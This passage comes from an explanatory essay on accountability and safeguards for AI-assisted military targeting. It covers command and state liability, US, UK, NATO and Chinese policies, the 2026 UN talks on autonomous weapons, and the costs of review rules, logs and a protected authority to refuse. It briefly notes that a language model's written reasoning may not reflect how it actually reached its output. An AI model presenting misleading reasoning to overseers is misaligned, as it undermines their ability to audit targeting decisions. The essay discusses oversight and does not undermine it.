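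The law is less clear about known error rates. Suppose again that a commander orders 500 attacks with a weapon that hits a wrong target 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 500 attacks hit the right target is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew that he would, in the ordinary course of events, hit civilians. The commander's lawyer would reply that each attack is a separate act, and that each time he was 98% sure the target was lawful. Every army fights with some known rate of error, and few people think this alone makes its commanders criminals, so the defence has the better argument at 2%, though its argument would be much weaker at 40%.

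Article 28 makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A subordinate must therefore have committed a crime first. Software isn't a subordinate in this sense, and an analyst who honestly believed a false label hasn't committed a war crime under Article 30. So Article 28 doesn't make the commander liable, even if he was negligent.

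A similar rule on commanders in customary law binds the United States. The Rome Statute binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States and Iran have not. The court therefore has no jurisdiction over the Minab strike unless Iran accepts its authority for that case or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, refers the case.

Other courts can convict for a less culpable state of mind. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and military codes often punish dereliction of duty or negligent killing. The case can therefore depend on what an officer saw on the screen. At Minab, a commander who ignored a warning about the record's age might be guilty of recklessness, but one who saw no warning probably wouldn't be.

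Armies had this problem before they had targeting software. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. The US military's investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but it did not classify the attack as a war crime because the personnel did not know they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments and nobody faced a criminal trial. Software could make such cases more common by giving many people the same honest mistaken belief.

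The state can be liable even when no individual is guilty. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including acts that violate orders, and it owes full reparation if they break international law. This rule is customary international law, so it binds the United States. A force that took all feasible precautions may not have broken the law, so the state isn't liable for every mistake. But if a headquarters never compared an old record with an available photograph, the victims don't need to prove which officer should have done it.

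Collecting the money is harder because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts usually can't try foreign states for acts of war. Iran sued the United States at the International Court in 1989 over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on board. It did not admit liability, and no court convicted any of the ship's crew.

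### What the policies add

Several governments have adopted policies on military AI that go beyond these general duties. The American, British and NATO quotations in this table come from The Cove's comparison.

| | Human role | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| **US Directive 3000.09 (2023)** | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
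| **UK JSP 936 (2024)** | "appropriate human oversight" | AI throughout defence |
| **NATO principles (2021, revised 2024)** | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | AI throughout defence |
| **Chinese working paper (2022)** | Human control, with the power to stop the weapon | Autonomous weapons |

Three of the four texts use the word "appropriate". Its flexibility is useful because a ship under missile attack and a planner with a month to decide need different procedures. But an analyst can't tell from it whether 20 seconds is enough to check a house. The imaginary Australian commander has to ask, under time pressure, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The Cove reports that published Australian doctrine doesn't answer this question.

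The American directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise judgement, which they may do by choosing where and when a weapon operates, without approving every attack. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A drone that selects a single vehicle may therefore need high-level permission. These rules don't apply to Maven, even if it proposes 1,000 buildings as targets, because it attacks nothing by itself.

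Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to support systems and to name one accountable person for each attack that uses them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that kill-chain software should count as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but a definition that included every database feeding a target list would overwhelm the reviewers.

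The government is already revising the directive. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that no company may, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, in which the Indian news agency IANS summarises reporting by The Washington Post.

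China wants to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its 2022 working paper lists five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. The list seems to imply that a weapon must have all five features to be banned. If so, its maker could avoid the ban by adding a stop button, and China would be free to build most of the autonomous weapons that other armies are building.

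### The British debate on letting machines choose

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. In Ukraine, drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

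The official is probably right about Britain's adversaries, but their indifference is a reason to drop the requirement only if human approval loses battles. It clearly can when a drone is jammed, because a drone that needs approval would be useless once it lost contact. The need to drop the requirement is less clear when an analyst at a headquarters is choosing among buildings.

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so the duty to verify targets would remain whatever the ministry decided. Someone would have to carry it out before launch, for example by checking that only military vehicles use a certain road. Such a check could work in a trench system that civilians left two years ago, but not in an inhabited town.

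British targeting also involves a choice that the law doesn't settle. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is in a compound near a site of great cultural importance and is about to leave for an unknown destination. The attack would be lawful, but he is in secret contact with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire. Software could estimate the chance of finding him again, but it could take the ceasefire talks into account only if someone had entered information about them and decided how much they mattered.

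Iain Overton of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence also objects to Britain's plans. In *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), he criticises the Ministry of Defence for the risk to human control and for failing to record civilian harm. If the ministry doesn't count the civilians killed when people choose the targets, it can't find out whether machines do better or worse.

### The United Nations talks

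Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

Disagreements about wording have often reflected disagreements about what to restrict. In the 2025 talks, most states wanted to stop limiting the discussion to "lethal" systems, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. Britain supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Austria and Belgium would have preferred to include "meaningful".

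In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or the need for them to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

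IANS reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the document. They also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. This clause was the part of the text closest to the work that Lavender and Maven do. A treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention could allow a force to approve a machine's list in a few seconds per name.

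The convention's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

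Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". Shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

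Countries other than Russia also resisted a binding treaty. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that China was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. Diplomats told The Guardian that the United States, unlike Russia, had looked for a compromise, although it was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

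Supporters of a treaty point to wider backing in the UN General Assembly. The ICRC cites a committee resolution there in which 163 states called for negotiations, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). These states could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. That would probably produce stronger rules, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out.

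### Does speed rule out human approval?

The argument from speed is that an army whose machines select targets will strike before an army that waits for people to approve each target. If both sides know this, neither can risk waiting. Hegseth made a similar point on 30 September, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he told troops, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

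The War on the Rocks article, which defends human oversight, accepts much of this argument. It divides the first day of the Iran war by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each decision. But that is the average time between strikes, and each decision can take longer because many reviewers can work at once. The number of reviewers needed on duty is the number of targets per day times the minutes spent on each, divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 10 minutes each would take about seven reviewers on duty around the clock. With 50 on duty, each target could get 72 minutes.

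An army can therefore handle a large number of targets by assigning more people, but more people don't help when a single decision has to be quick. A missile launcher that drives away after five minutes will escape if the review takes ten, however many reviewers there are, and a ship facing a dozen incoming missiles may have less than a minute to respond. The argument from speed is strong in these cases. It is weak for buildings, which don't move. The school in Minab, for example, had been separate from the naval base for about a decade.

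The article in War on the Rocks recommends that governments redesign oversight instead of dropping it. AI could search for precedents or warn that a strike would offend an ally, or a second program could look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to every recommendation. The article concedes that questioning a machine can use up the time the machine saved, and that people may defer to the second program as readily as to the first. The second program would also need its own evidence, just as a second human reviewer does.

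Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose changing the human role as machines become more autonomous. People would question and validate each output of a system that only recommends, and step in at fixed points when a system carries out limited tasks. With highly autonomous systems, they would mostly set limits and test the system before use. Annett and Giordano would also require human approval when an operation escalates past a certain threshold. Their proposal sensibly allows different rules for missile defence and for a list of houses, but they report no trials of it.

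The article also argues that restraint is a military advantage for democracies, because it keeps allies together and voters willing to support a war. This is plausible but would be hard to measure. A government that thinks it is about to lose a battle may give little weight to an advantage that takes years to appear.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Armed forces could combine several safeguards, each aimed at a different failure. The times in the table are rough estimates.

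| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits set before use** | A system operates where nobody has tested it | None during the attack, but targets outside the limits escape |
| **Evidence independent of the system** | All the reviewers trust the same false record | Minutes to hours per target |
| **Minimum review time** | Approval becomes a formality | 167 staff hours for 1,000 targets at 10 minutes each |
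| **Display of data age and uncertainty** | An old or doubtful label looks certain | Seconds per target |
| **Logged reasons** | Nobody can reconstruct why a strike happened | About 8 staff hours for 1,000 targets at 30 seconds each |
| **Training** | Staff trust software too much or lose their own skills | None during the attack, but days or weeks beforehand |
| **Protected authority to refuse** | Staff approve doubtful targets under pressure | A delay or a lost target for some refusals |

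Limits set in advance are well suited to weapons that may lose contact with their operators. A commander could let a drone attack armoured vehicles within a three-kilometre square for 20 minutes, after checking that no civilian traffic uses the area. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to keep to the time and area their commander intended, and to stop or ask for instructions if they cannot. The argument for such limits is that less can change in 20 minutes than in a week, though this rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Decision-support systems need limits too, such as a threshold that nobody may lower just because aircraft are available.

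Evidence from outside the system, such as a recent photograph, would probably have helped most at Minab. No experiment has measured how many wrong targets a rule requiring such evidence would catch. The time this takes depends on how selectively a force applies the rule. If 200 of 1,000 targets are fixed sites in towns and each takes 20 minutes to compare with a recent image, eight analysts could finish in just over eight hours. The Cove suggests a set of questions for legal officers, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". It also suggests having a second person approve riskier strikes, which would add little if that person consulted the same database.

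The evidence for a minimum review time is better, though limited. In the experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, people noticed fewer of a computer's mistakes when they had less time. In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls on armies to keep the speed and scale of these systems within what their users can mentally handle. A fixed minimum is a crude way to do this. Ten minutes is too long when the target is a tank firing in an open desert, and may be too short when it is an apartment block. A tired reviewer can also just wait for the time to pass. A force would do better to vary the minimum by type of target and cap the number of targets each reviewer handles in a shift.

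Showing the age of the data takes almost no work once engineers have built the display, but people may ignore it, as commanders choosing targets in Iran reportedly ignored warnings about old records. The Cove's proposed flag for doubtful data wouldn't stop a strike either, though it would change the paperwork and the later review. A stronger rule for fixed sites in towns would prevent approval until someone had opened a recent image. Uncertainty is harder to display well. "Of the last 100 targets with this score, 71 proved to be military" would help an officer more than "0.94", but an army can provide that figure only if it investigates its strikes afterwards.

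Logs help investigators more than they help the officer making the decision. War on the Rocks points out that the review of the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed, which nobody can do if the steps that led to a target can't be traced. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want armies to preserve the written reasoning that language models produce. That reasoning is worth keeping, but it may not reflect how the model reached its output. A log should also record the data and software version behind the recommendation, any warnings on the screen, and the officer's own reason for approving. Such a record could prove that a commander knew about a problem, which gives some commanders a motive to leave things out. The software should therefore record the warnings automatically.

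The evidence that training helps is mixed. The West Point experiment couldn't show that training protected the cadets from wrong advice. The Patriot shootings are stronger evidence that the wrong training does harm. The Cove recommends that Australian officers study AI-supported targeting at staff college, and notes that training changes even more slowly than doctrine. Officers would also need regular practice without the software, or they may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

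Soldiers already have a formal duty to disobey an obviously criminal order, and The Cove reminds its readers that "You can say no". But an order to attack a doubtful target is rarely obviously criminal, and an officer whose superiors keep demanding more targets may expect that refusing will harm her career. Nobody seems to have tested how much protecting officers who refuse would change this.

Paperwork can also influence the choice. In his counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay and requires a signed explanation from anyone who rejects a request. That makes sense when hostile drones are overhead and a clerk is holding up the equipment. If an army applied the same rule to target lists, approving a doubtful building would be easier than rejecting it. The army could instead let any reviewer stop an attack on a fixed site until a more senior officer overruled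 the reviewer and signed an explanation.
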